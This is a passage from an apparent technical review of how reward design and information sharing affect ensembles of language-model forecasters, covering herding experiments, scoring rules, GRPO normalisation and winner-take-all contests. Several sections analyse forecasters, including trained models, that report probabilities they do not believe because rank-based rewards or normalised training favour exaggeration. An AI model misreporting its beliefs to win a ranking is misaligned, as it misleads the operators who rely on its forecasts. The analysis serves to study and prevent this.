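When forecasters have no wish to agree, w is 0.5. If we borrow the figure of 19 per cent for h, w falls to about 0.45. The typical member's squared error then rises by only 1 per cent, from 0.500 to 0.506, but the squared error of the average forecast rises by 18 per cent, from 0.275 to 0.325, because the error correlation rises from 0.50 to 0.60. This model is simpler than the paper's, and the 19 per cent may not carry over exactly, but it shows that a wish to agree can harm the ensemble's accuracy much more than each forecaster's own.

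In earlier models of point forecasts (single numbers), when herding was strong, publishing more information could make forecasts less accurate because everyone relied on it too heavily. *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts* finds that this problem disappears when experts report whole distributions. That result doesn't necessarily hold for yes-or-no questions, where a forecast is a single probability with no separate centre and width.

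### Populations of models with visible popularity counts

Experiments suggest that language models can herd without any reward for agreeing. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted the Music Lab experiment, in which people chose among unfamiliar songs in several separate online markets. The new version used 13 models and 48 newly generated songs. Each agent saw all the titles, picked four songs, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

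For each model, one population of 1,440 agents chose without seeing anyone else's recommendations. Eight populations of 720 saw how many recommendations each song had received so far, with the titles in random order. Eight more also saw counts, but with the most popular songs listed first. Each population started from zero and saw only its own counts, so the researchers could check whether the same songs won every time.

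Hashemi and colleagues measured the effect of the counts with Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over songs of p × log(p/q), where p is a song's share of recommendations in a population that saw counts and q is its share in the population that did not. It is zero if the shares are identical. The models' average divergence was about nine times the human figure when the titles were in random order, and about four times when they were in order of popularity. Models that do not reason at length before answering diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models with titles in random order, and 3.2 times as far with titles in order of popularity. GPT-5 came close to the human figure when titles were in order of popularity, while the small model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as GPT-5.

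Early choices had lasting effects. For all 13 models, when titles were listed in order of popularity, a song's share of the first 30 agents' choices predicted its later success better than its appeal in the independent population did. Among people, later choices tended to correct earlier ones. In 15 of the 16 Music Lab populations that saw counts, the second half of the choices matched the songs' independent appeal better than the first half did. The models showed no consistent correction of this kind. More capable models diverged less, but did not necessarily correct early mistakes.

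No song is the correct answer, so these figures measure how much the agents depended on each other, not how accurate they were. The comparison with people is also rough, because the human participants listened to the songs, downloaded them instead of recommending them, and could sample as many as they liked. The counts could also affect which songs an agent picked to look at, and it could recommend only songs it had picked. When agents could pick 12 songs instead of four, divergence fell. A forecaster with a fixed question doesn't have this selection step, so the effect on forecasts may be smaller. The experiment gave agents no incentive for conformity or accuracy, so we can't tell from it whether a reward would have reduced the herding.

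### Which peers change a model's answer

Questions with correct answers show more directly when models follow others. Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*, mostly used GPT-4o mini and multiple-choice questions. They told the model what another agent had answered, choosing that answer from the model's own list of possibilities, and recorded how often the model changed its answer. It switched 48 per cent of the time when the other agent gave the answer the model had rated second most likely, and 29 per cent of the time when the other agent gave the one it had rated least likely.

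The model switched most often when it gave its own answer a low probability and the peer's answer a high one. This resembles sensible updating, because a forecaster should be easier to persuade when it is unsure. But the model was also swayed by labels describing expertise the peer did not have. On graduate-level science questions, it switched 72 per cent of the time when the peer was labelled an expert in the subject and 46 per cent when the peer was labelled an expert in another field.

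Following a plausible peer reduced accuracy on two of the factual tests, partly because of the tests' design. If the model's first answer was right, switching to its second choice always made it wrong. Real peers would often agree with the model or have evidence of their own.

Cho and colleagues also ran groups of five agents on 500 hard factual questions. In some groups, agents saw each other's answers with reasons, attributed to people with graduate degrees and with opposing views first. These agents switched answers 63 per cent of the time. In other groups, agents saw answers without reasons, attributed to people with high school diplomas and with agreeing views first. These agents switched 36 per cent of the time. The groups that switched more were right on 29 per cent of the questions, and the others on 16 per cent.

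A group counted as right only if all five agents agreed on the correct answer. The groups that switched less agreed more often (69 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent), but only about a quarter of their unanimous answers were correct, compared with more than half in the groups that saw reasons. Agents that reasoned step by step without seeing each other's answers were unanimous on only 28 per cent of the questions, but about four-fifths of those answers were correct. Agreement among agents that had not communicated was therefore much better evidence of a correct answer. The written reasons probably also helped more than the switching itself did.

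These experiments set no reward either, but they tested instructions. The switching rate on the factual questions was 55 per cent whether agents were told "Please be stubborn", "Please be agreeable" or neither. If this holds for newer models, asking agents to be independent may be less effective than changing what they see.

### Does an exchange of views make forecasts better?

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested the effect of sharing forecasts on 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus forecasting tournament for AI systems. Groups of three models first forecast separately. Each model then saw all three forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and gave a new forecast. Each group consisted of either GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro or three copies of one of these models. The members either all received the same background information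 or each received a different part of it.

The researchers compared the log loss of the median forecast before and after the exchange. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened, so a lower value is better.

| Group | Background information | Log loss before | Log loss after | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
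| Mixed models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Copies of one model | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

Only the first result is statistically significant, and it would narrowly miss the usual threshold after a standard correction for running four tests. The gain is also small, about 4 per cent. The contrast between mixed models and copies is somewhat more convincing than the table's first row alone. With shared information, the two changes differ by 0.04, or roughly two and a half standard errors. This may be because a different model sometimes contributes something new, while a copy mostly repeats the same argument.

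Dividing the information among the models made little difference, but this was a poor test of whether models can pool information. Schneider and Schramm took the background information from comments on Metaculus and had a model summarise it. Models given all of it forecast no better in the first round than models given none, so there may have been little useful information to share. The models received no reward for either forecast.

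*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested pooling with facts that did matter. Such comparisons are often flawed because a discussion uses much more computing than a single answer, so the paper compared each group with as many independent agents as could run on the same number of generated tokens.

When every agent saw the same material, discussion did not help. Four copies of a Qwen model answered 89.9 per cent of graduate-level science questions correctly after two rounds of debate, which did not reliably beat even a single agent. A smaller Qwen model did no better in six other comparisons. None of three published methods for combining agents beat a majority vote with the same budget on any of the six benchmarks.

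The result was different when He and colleagues used 65 decision problems in which the shared facts pointed to the wrong option and the facts needed to reject it were split among four agents. The agents reached 68.8 per cent accuracy after two rounds of debate and 95.9 per cent when they simply forwarded their private facts. When agents worked independently on the same budget, the chance that at least one was right was only about 65 per cent, so no method of choosing among their answers could have done as well.

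That comparison overstates the benefit of exchange, because the independent agents lacked facts they needed. A single agent with all the facts and the same budget was right 94.2 per cent of the time, almost the same as the group. Exchange therefore made up for the operator having divided the information, but added little or nothing beyond that. It is useful when no agent can see everything, for example because the documents are too long or belong to different organisations.

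Accuracy was lower when the agents added comments to the facts they forwarded (88.1 per cent) than when they forwarded only the facts, because some comments contained misleading arguments. This fits the cascade model, in which people pass on conclusions but not the evidence behind them. The comparisons involved no reward, although He and colleagues tested credit rules in separate training experiments.

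### Controlling what each forecaster sees

An operator can limit herding without changing the reward by controlling when forecasters see each other's forecasts. In the simplest arrangement, every forecaster submits a forecast before seeing anyone else's. The operator then discloses the forecasts or the evidence behind them and asks for revisions. In the cascade example, this preserves every private signal because nobody can copy anyone in the first round. The operator can also keep the forecasts from both rounds and use resolved questions to learn which round to rely on. Schneider and Schramm used two rounds in this way, and their results suggest using revised forecasts for ensembles of different models but not for copies of one model.

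In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), several agents search for information and forecast independently. A supervising model then reads their reasoning and looks for disagreements, instead of merging their probabilities directly. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that the system matched the accuracy of expert human forecasters. The system also adjusts its final probabilities, so this result doesn't show how much the independent first forecasts contributed.

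Sealing forecasts does not make forecasters independent if they all read the same documents. Song's *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* tested agents that traded cryptocurrencies and never communicated. As the share of documents they had in common rose from none to all, the average correlation between their trades rose from 0.04 to 0.41. Their average profits did not consistently improve. Agents that search the web can also find and copy the same betting odds or published forecasts.

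Operators can also give each agent different evidence. Xu and colleagues report that assigning unique subsets of evidence avoids herding and leads agents to make more substantial revisions. That claim is based on an experiment by Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*. They collected up to 20 documents for each of 250 resolved Polymarket questions, a set they call PolyGym, and also used 231 questions from the forecasting benchmark FutureX. Three copies of GPT-5.4 mini all read the more relevant half of the documents, and the researchers divided the other half among them. After forecasting, the agents exchanged arguments and the documents they had cited, but not their probabilities, and then forecast again.

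In the comparison group, all three agents read all the evidence and saw each other's probabilities. They initially disagreed about as much as the agents with divided evidence, but one round of discussion removed about three-quarters of that disagreement and left their errors almost perfectly correlated. The agents with divided evidence converged far less and were more accurate. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better) before any final adjustment.

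| Evidence | What agents exchanged | PolyGym | FutureX |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents read everything | Arguments and probabilities | 0.1815 | 0.2433 |
| All agents read everything | Arguments and cited documents | 0.1649 | 0.2426 |
| Partly divided | Arguments and cited documents | 0.1647 | 0.2212 |

The middle row shows that hiding the probabilities also helped, though the survey's summary mentions only the division of evidence. On PolyGym, hiding the probabilities produced almost the entire gain, and dividing the documents added nothing measurable. On FutureX, hiding the probabilities made little difference, and dividing the documents accounted for the improvement. Doing both worked best on both sets of questions, but the experiment doesn't show when each is needed.

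Dividing the evidence among agents also helped when they didn't discuss it. On PolyGym, agents that read different documents and never communicated scored 0.1698, better than the 0.1815 of agents that read everything and then debated. Giving every question the same probability, equal to the proportion of questions that resolved "yes", would also have beaten the debating agents, with a score of 0.1782, though a forecaster wouldn't know that proportion in advance.

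Dividing the evidence among agents would complicate scoring them individually, because an agent that receives poor documents may forecast worse than the others even if it is equally skilled. Li and colleagues, who did not reward their agents, ranked the remaining documents by relevance and dealt them out in turn so that no agent received all the best ones. An operator who rewards forecasters individually would need a similar arrangement, or enough questions for differences in document quality to average out.

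## Paying each forecaster for its own accuracy

The simplest way to reward a forecaster is with an individual score, which depends only on its own forecast and the outcome. FutureWorld and *AlphaBet*, the training systems described earlier, both reward models this way. If the scoring rule is chosen well, a forecaster does best by reporting exactly what it believes. But the score gives it no reason to form that belief independently of other forecasters.

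### Why the true belief is the best report

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) calls a rule strictly proper if a forecaster expects a higher score from reporting the probability it believes than from reporting any other.

In symbols, the Brier score is a penalty of (p − y)², where p is the reported probability and y is the outcome (1 or 0). A forecaster that believes q and reports p therefore expects a penalty of

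q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Multiplying out both sides confirms that they are equal. The last term, q(1 − q), is the forecaster's own uncertainty about the event and does not depend on its report. The term (p − q)² is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the forecaster minimizes its expected penalty only by reporting what it actually believes. If it believes the probability is 0.7, it expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.25 for reporting 0.9.

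The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Its expected value is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), with slope q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p) in p. The slope is zero only at p = q, so this score is strictly proper too. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster that gives 0.001 to an event that happens scores −6.9, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

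Some training programs avoid extreme scores by treating any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. *AlphaBet* points out that the logarithmic score is then no longer strictly proper. A forecaster that believes the probability is 0.0005 does better by reporting 0, because its score is slightly higher if the event doesn't happen and the same if it does.

Plausible scores can fail much worse than this. If the penalty were the distance between p and y, its expected value would be q + p(1 − 2q). When q is above 0.5, this falls as p rises, so a forecaster that believes 0.7 minimizes its expected penalty by reporting 1.

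### An honest forecaster uses what it sees

The proof holds for any belief, however the forecaster formed it. Suppose a forecaster would report 0.6 on its own, but seeing another forecast raises its belief to 0.8. Still reporting 0.6 would add 0.2², or 0.04, to its expected Brier penalty. A proper score therefore rewards it for moving towards the other forecast, as long as that forecast contains real evidence.

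The earlier example of ten forecasters with private readings of a number T shows how this affects the combined forecast. If each forecaster's reward is minus its squared error and none sees another's report, each reports half its reading, because the member error given earlier, (1 − w)² + w², is lowest at w = 1/2. If all ten readings are public instead, the best estimate is their sum divided by 11, because the shared starting point of 0 carries as much weight as one reading. The expected squared error of that estimate is 1/11.

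| | Sealed forecasts | All readings shared |
|---|---|---|
| Member error | 0.5 | 0.091 |
| Error correlation | 0.5 | 1 |
| Effective number of forecasters | 1.8 | 1 |
| Combined error | 0.275 | 0.091 |

When the ten forecasters share all their readings, they report the same number, so averaging their forecasts gains nothing, but the combined error falls to a third of what it was. Agreement does no harm by itself, and an operator who monitored only the error correlation would wrongly conclude that sharing had made the ensemble worse. This result assumes that the forecasters pool the readings correctly, which the language models in the discussion experiments often failed to do.

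### The falling value of one's own evidence

Sharing readings weakens a forecaster's incentive to gather its own evidence. A forecaster that sees k other readings can reach an expected squared error of 1/(k + 1) without taking its own reading and 1/(k + 2) if it takes one. Its own reading therefore reduces this error by 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)), which shrinks as k grows.

| Other readings visible | Reduction in error from one's own |
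|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.033 |
| 9 | 0.009 |

A forecaster that can see nine readings loses only 0.009 by copying their pooled estimate instead of gathering its own evidence. If gathering evidence takes money or computing time, it doesn't take much of either to make copying the better choice.

Suppose a reading costs the equivalent of 0.04 in squared error. The forecasters take turns, and each can work out the earlier readings from the earlier forecasts. The first four buy a reading, and the other six repeat the fourth forecast. The expected squared error is 0.2 for that forecast and 0.21 for the plain average of all ten. If the forecasts are sealed, all ten forecasters buy a reading, because it reduces each one's expected squared error by 0.5. The operator then has ten readings instead of four, but a plain average of the sealed forecasts wastes so much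 of this evidence that its expected squared error is higher, at 0.275.

An operator could also keep the forecasts open and increase the reward for accuracy. Multiplying a proper score by a positive constant keeps honest reporting optimal and makes evidence more valuable to the forecaster. But once nine readings are visible, the operator would have to multiply the score by 55 to restore the original motive to gather evidence.

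*Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) notes that not every proper score gives forecasters a reason to gather costly information, and finds that the quadratic (Brier) and logarithmic scores are each best under different conditions. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) considers a rule that pays 1 if the forecast is on the correct side of 50 per cent and nothing otherwise. Honest reporting is optimal under this rule, but the rule isn't strictly proper, because every report on the same side earns the same. If the event has even odds, a signal that is right three-quarters of the time raises the chance of payment from 0.5 to 0.75, so a forecaster that cares only about its average payment would pay up to 0.25 for the signal.

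If other forecasts already imply a probability of 90 per cent, the same signal is worth nothing under this rule. Even a contrary signal lowers the probability only to 75 per cent, so the forecaster would choose the same side either way. Under the Brier and logarithmic scores, the signal still has some value.

| Score | Value of the signal at 50% | Value at 90% | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
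| Correct side of 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0% |
| Brier | 0.063 | 0.010 | 15% |
| Logarithmic | 0.131 | 0.049 | 37% |

The rows use different units, so only the last column can be used to compare the scores. In this example, the logarithmic score preserves the most incentive because it still gives a substantial reward for distinguishing a 96 per cent chance from a 90 per cent chance.

The evidence from language models is indirect but consistent with this. *AlphaBet* trained a model to search for news as well as to forecast, without showing it anyone else's forecasts. When other models forecast from the articles it found, their Brier scores were 0.011 to 0.016 better (on a scale from 0 to 2) than when they used articles found by the untrained model. OpenForecaster, another training method, gives the model ready-made evidence and rewards only the forecast. When a model trained this way later had to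 find its own evidence, it made 8.3 searches and other tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. A model that sees other forecasts during training might also learn to search less, though neither experiment tested this.

### Pushing the average outwards

An operator can keep forecasts sealed and still recover most of the accuracy that plain averaging loses. In the example, each forecaster halves its reading because one reading is unreliable. Averaging the ten reports keeps that halving, although ten readings together are much more reliable than one. The plain average is the sum of the readings divided by 20, while the best estimate is the sum divided by 11. Multiplying the average by 20/11, or about 1.8, reduces the error from 0.275 to 0.091, the same as with full sharing. The operator still pays each forecaster for the accuracy of its unadjusted report, so the correction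 doesn't change what it should report.

In statistics, extremizing means moving the average forecast further from the forecasters' shared starting point. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) finds that even a well-weighted average is under-confident, especially when the forecasters have very different information.

The right amount of adjustment depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. If all ten have the same reading, perhaps because they found the same document, their average is already the best estimate, with an error of 0.5. Multiplying it by 20/11 raises the error to 0.83. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) gives an example in which the best combined forecast moves from 2/3 to 4/5 as the overlap falls. The earlier formula for combining independent evidence also gives 4/5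 for two forecasts of 2/3 when the shared odds are even. The average of a team of superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) often needs little or no adjustment, according to *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014). This may be because they have already shared much of what they know.

In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) asked how much an operator who doesn't know the overlap can be sure of improving on the shared starting point. They measured this against the improvement possible for someone who knew everything the forecasters knew. With five forecasters, plain averaging guarantees at least 34 per cent of that person's improvement, and pushing the average away from the starting point by a well-chosen multiplier guarantees 41 per cent. The best multiplier approaches √3, about 1.73, as the number of forecasters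 grows. The guarantee requires that each extra piece of information be worth less than the one before, so it excludes cases like the two connectors in the previous section, where neither fact is worth anything without the other. It also requires the operator to know the starting point. Neyman and Roughgarden show that no method can do much better than a plain average without that knowledge.

*Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* proposes a method for when the operator doesn't know the starting point, which is to ask each forecaster for its own estimate and its guess of the others' average. In the ten-forecaster example, a forecaster's own estimate is half of the way from the starting point to its reading, and its guess about the others is a quarter of the way, so doubling the average guess and subtracting the average estimate gives the starting point. If the estimates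 average 5 and the guesses average 4, the starting point is 3, and the corrected forecast is 3 + 20/11 × 2, or about 6.6. The operator still needs to know how noisy the readings are.

Moving forecasts further from 50 per cent improved accuracy in one test on language models and slightly reduced it in another. *AIA Forecaster* averaged ten forecasts per question from one system and multiplied the log-odds of the average by √3, which turns 70 per cent into 81. Averaging improved the Brier score from 0.1182 for a single forecast to 0.1140, and the multiplication improved it further to 0.1076, a larger gain than from averaging. A multiplier fitted to a different set of questions did less well, at 0.1104. But Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found that the same type of correction made the forecasts of a GPT-5.1 system slightly worse, raising the Brier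 score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. In that study, averaging ten runs of the system reduced the score by 6.6 per cent.

The theory may not explain either result. Ten runs of one system share most of their information, so their combined forecast should need little adjustment toward 0% or 100%. The gain in the earlier study may have come from correcting a model whose forecasts were too close to 50%, and newer models may not need that correction.

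The correction in *AIA Forecaster* also pushes forecasts away from 50 per cent rather than from the shared starting point. Suppose everyone knows that events of a certain kind happen 10 per cent of the time, and the average forecast for one of them is 30 per cent. Pushing away from 50 per cent lowers the forecast to 19 per cent, back towards the starting point. Multiplying its log-odds distance from 10 per cent by the same factor raises it to 54 per cent. An operator who picks the wrong reference point can therefore move a forecast in the wrong direction.

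### Does comparing samples turn training into a contest?

Training a forecaster on its own score often involves a comparison that looks like competition. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, samples several forecasts from one model on the same question and scores each one. It then subtracts the group's average from each score and makes the forecasts that scored above average more likely.

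Subtracting the average doesn't change which report is best. With G forecasts in a group, a forecast's score minus the group average equals

(1 − 1/G) × (its own score − the average score of the other forecasts)

A forecaster's report doesn't affect the others' scores, so those scores cancel when the forecaster compares two possible reports. Witkowski and colleagues use this fact to design payments. Adding or subtracting an amount that depends only on the outcome and other people's reports doesn't change the incentive to be honest. *AlphaBet* proves a similar result for training, where subtracting the average score multiplies the expected adjustment by 1 − 1/G but doesn't change its direction.

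Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which does change the incentive. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7 and the model produces two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.9. The table shows the reward for the honest forecast of 0.7 under the Brier score.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average subtracted | −0.04 | +0.16 | +0.02 |
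| Also divided by standard deviation | −1 | +1 | −0.4 |

After the division, only the ranking of the two forecasts matters. The exaggerated forecast scores better 70 per cent of the time, so the training program reinforces it. The effect is weaker in larger groups, but the size of a mistake still counts for less than it should.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, measured the damage by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, with the logarithmic score to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell. The model's stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. The share of correct yes-or-no predictions was almost the same (67 and 68 per cent), so an operator who checked only that figure would have missed the problem. *AlphaBet* found the same pattern in forecasts of real events under both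 the Brier and logarithmic scores. It also shows that when there are more than two possible outcomes, the division can distort forecasts in ways other than overconfidence.

### One model, five proper scores

Every strictly proper score makes honesty optimal. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice between them still matters by training the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b separately on five of them. They trained it on 7,076 questions about news events, gave it summaries of earlier articles, and subtracted the group average from each reward without dividing by the standard deviation. They then tested each version on 965 other questions.

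Three of the scores are less familiar than the Brier and logarithmic scores. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²). The Beta(2,8) score puts more weight on errors at low probabilities, and the Beta(8,8) score puts more weight on errors at probabilities near 50 per cent.

Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate how much of each version's improvement came from changes in bias, information and noise. Bias is a general tendency to forecast too high or too low. Information is the variation in forecasts that follows the outcomes, and noise is the variation that doesn't. The last three columns of the table show each component's contribution as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score. Negative numbers mean training made that component worse.

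| Training score | Brier score | Calibration error | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |
| Untrained | 0.1861 | 0.110 | – | – | – |

All five versions were significantly more accurate than the untrained model. For four of the five, most of the gain came from reducing bias. The logarithmic and Brier versions were almost equally accurate, but the logarithmic version had less noise and the Brier version made better use of information.

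The small differences in accuracy are not reliable, because each row comes from a single training run. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the logarithmic and Brier training three times each, the logarithmic version had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662), but the runs within each condition differed by more than that. The contrast between noise and information persisted. The Beta(8,8) version also wrote about seven times as much text per answer as the spherical version, so the five versions did not use equal amounts of computing.

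Individual training also reduced the gain from asking one model several times. Taking the median of five answers improved the untrained model's Brier score by 3.9 per cent, but the trained versions' scores by only 1.6 to 2.3 per cent. Training had probably removed some of the random variation that a median cancels. The trained versions were still better overall, and the median of five answers from the Brier version scored 0.1610.

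Turtel and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might gain from mixing models trained on different scores, since their errors have different sources. They did not test this, and no one seems to have tested it since. The gain could be small, because all five versions started from the same model and learned from the same questions and articles. A fair test would compare an ensemble of one answer from each version with an ensemble of five answers from the Brier version.

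The closest evidence comes from a model trained only on its own Brier score. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained the version of gpt-oss-120b that filled two of the five places in Aitchison and colleagues' best ensemble. Mantic trained it on about 10,000 questions and chose the Brier score because training was less stable with the logarithmic score. Training raised the model's own score from 38.6 to 45.8 points, on a scale where a constant forecast of 50 per cent scores 0. Removing the model from the ensemble lowered the ensemble's score by about 0.6 points, more than removing any other member except Grok 4. Training on an individual score can therefore produce a model that is useful to an ensemble, even though the reward doesn't depend on the other members' forecasts. But the other members were different models to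 begin with, so the ensemble's variety may not have come from the training.

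## Paying only the most accurate forecaster

Many forecasting competitions are winner-take-all contests, which pay only the forecaster with the best score instead of rewarding every forecaster for their individual score. Witkowski and colleagues point out that one large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and costs less to administer. An operator who tests several models and keeps only the one at the top of the leaderboard is also running such a contest. Organisers usually rank entrants with a proper scoring rule, but reporting honestly is no longer a forecaster's best strategy when only the ranking matters.

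### Why honest forecasts lose

Suppose two forecasters both believe that an event has a probability of 0.7, and the one with the better Brier score wins a prize. If both report 0.7, they tie, and each wins half the time. If one reports 0.71 instead, it scores better whenever the event happens, so it wins with probability 0.7. The change adds only 0.0001 to its expected Brier penalty, and the size of the penalty doesn't affect the prize.

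The other forecaster can respond with 0.72, and so on until both report 1. Neither then gains by changing its report, because a lower report would win only the 30 per cent of the time that the event doesn't happen, while staying tied wins half the time. The combined forecast is now 1, and its expected squared error has risen from 0.21 to 0.30.

Forecasters who disagree have a similar motive to misreport. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, one forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.8, and its rival reports 0.9. If the first forecaster reports honestly, it wins only if the event doesn't happen, so it expects a 20 per cent chance of winning. Reporting anything above 0.9 raises that chance to 80 per cent, because it then wins if the event happens.

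In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) studied a milder incentive, in which each of two forecasters earns a mixture of a proper score and a bonus for beating the other. They found that forecasters who care about their rank typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe. Even a very small bonus can have this effect. In the first example above, moving from 0.7 to 0.71 raises the chance of the bonus by 0.2, so any bonus worth more than 0.0005 on the Brier scale outweighs the loss of accuracy. That figure assumes that the forecaster knows exactly what its rival will report, and uncertainty about the rival's report weakens the incentive to exaggerate.

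### Diversity without information

With more entrants, a contest can spread forecasts apart. Suppose ten forecasters all believe an event has probability 0.7, and tied winners split the prize. If seven report 1 and three report 0, each of the seven expects 0.7/7 of the prize and each of the three expects 0.3/3, so everyone expects a tenth. Switching from 1 to 0 would lower a forecaster's expected share to 0.3/4, or 0.075, and switching from 0 to 1 would lower it to 0.7/8, or 0.0875. A report between 0 and 1 would never win, because some rival is always exactly right. The reports are therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report.

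The mean of these reports is still 0.7. The diversity term has risen from 0 to 0.21, but the forecasters' average error has risen by the same amount, so the combined forecast is no better. This resembles the learner collusion described earlier, except that each forecaster moves its report away from its belief for its own benefit.

The ten forecasters also need a way to decide who reports 0. If they can't coordinate, each can choose at random, and in equilibrium each reports 1 with a probability of about 0.71. The number reporting 1 then varies by chance, which makes the combined forecast worse than an honest one.

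| | Honest reports | Seven report 1, three report 0 | Each chooses at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member error | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Diversity term | 0 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Combined error | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

*Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result for forecasters with identical beliefs. Once the number of entrants exceeds 1 divided by the probability of the less likely outcome, every equilibrium in which no one randomises has some entrants reporting 0 and the rest reporting 1. For a shared belief of 0.7, that threshold is about 3.3, so four entrants are enough. Such an equilibrium is certain to exist at twice the threshold, which here means seven entrants. As the contest grows, the share of entrants reporting 1 approaches their shared belief.

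An observer can therefore recover the shared belief from the whole set of reports, but learns almost nothing from the winner's report alone, because the winner may be no better informed than the others and may just have happened to pick the right outcome.

The theorem applies mainly to contests with few questions. Each combination of outcomes counts separately, so ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible results, and such an equilibrium is guaranteed to exist only if there are at least 2,048 entrants. An ensemble of ten models answering 50 questions has far too few entrants for that guarantee, and Frongillo and colleagues suspect that forecasters in smaller contests may do better with less extreme reports.

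### How rivalry shifts weight to private information

The outcome is more useful when forecasters know different things. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) analyses a contest in which a very large number of entrants guess a number and the closest guess wins a prize. The set-up matches the earlier example, where forecasters all know the mean of T and each have a private reading of T.

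In such a large contest, a forecaster wins only if its guess is almost exactly right, and it then shares the prize with everyone else who made the same guess. Its expected reward from guessing c is therefore proportional to

(how likely T is to equal c, given its own reading) / (how many rivals guess c when T equals c)

The honest guess maximizes the numerator, and a small move away from that guess barely reduces it because the curve is flat at its peak. Honest rivals all lean towards the shared mean, so fewer of them are right when T is far from it. A small move further from the shared mean therefore reduces the denominator more than the numerator, and the forecaster gains by giving more weight to its own reading.

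In the example, an honest forecaster reports half its reading. If all its rivals are honest, its best response is to report its reading in full. But if all its rivals report in full, they no longer crowd around the shared mean, and its best response is the honest half. The equilibrium lies between the two. Ottaviani and Sørensen's formula for the weight on the private reading is

w = (√(r² + 4r) − r) / 2

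where r is the variance of T divided by the variance of the noise. The honest weight is r/(1 + r), which is always smaller. In the example, r is 1, and the contest raises the weight from 0.5 to about 0.62.

Raising the weight from 0.5 to 1 would double each member's expected squared error, from 0.5 to 1, but cut the error of the ten forecasters' average from 0.275 to 0.10. The contest raises it only to 0.62, where the member error is 0.53 and the combined error is 0.18. The combined error is a third lower than at 0.5 because the average relies less on the shared mean.

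### When the strategic average is better

Exaggeration can also go too far. For N forecasters with independent noise and a prior variance of 1, the combined error is (1 − w)² + w²/(Nr). It is lowest at w = Nr/(Nr + 1) and rises equally on both sides. A weight above the honest one therefore improves the average exactly when

w < 2Nr/(Nr + 1) − r/(r + 1)

With ten forecasters and r = 1, the limit is 1.32, so any exaggeration up to full reporting helps. More generally, full reporting makes the average more accurate than honest reporting does when N is greater than 2 + 1/r. With r = 1, full reporting makes the average less accurate for two forecasters, makes no difference for three, and improves it for four or more.

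The contest can fail this test when private evidence is very weak. The table shows the average of ten entrants drawn from a very large contest.

| Noise variance | Honest weight | Contest weight | Combined error, honest | Combined error, contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.618 | 0.275 | 0.184 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.270 | 0.835 | 0.606 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.981 | 0.909 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.998 | 1.036 |

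In the last row, the entrants know almost nothing beyond the shared mean, but they still spread out their guesses to avoid splitting the prize. The guesses vary nearly as much as T itself, and ten guesses are too few for the differences to average out.

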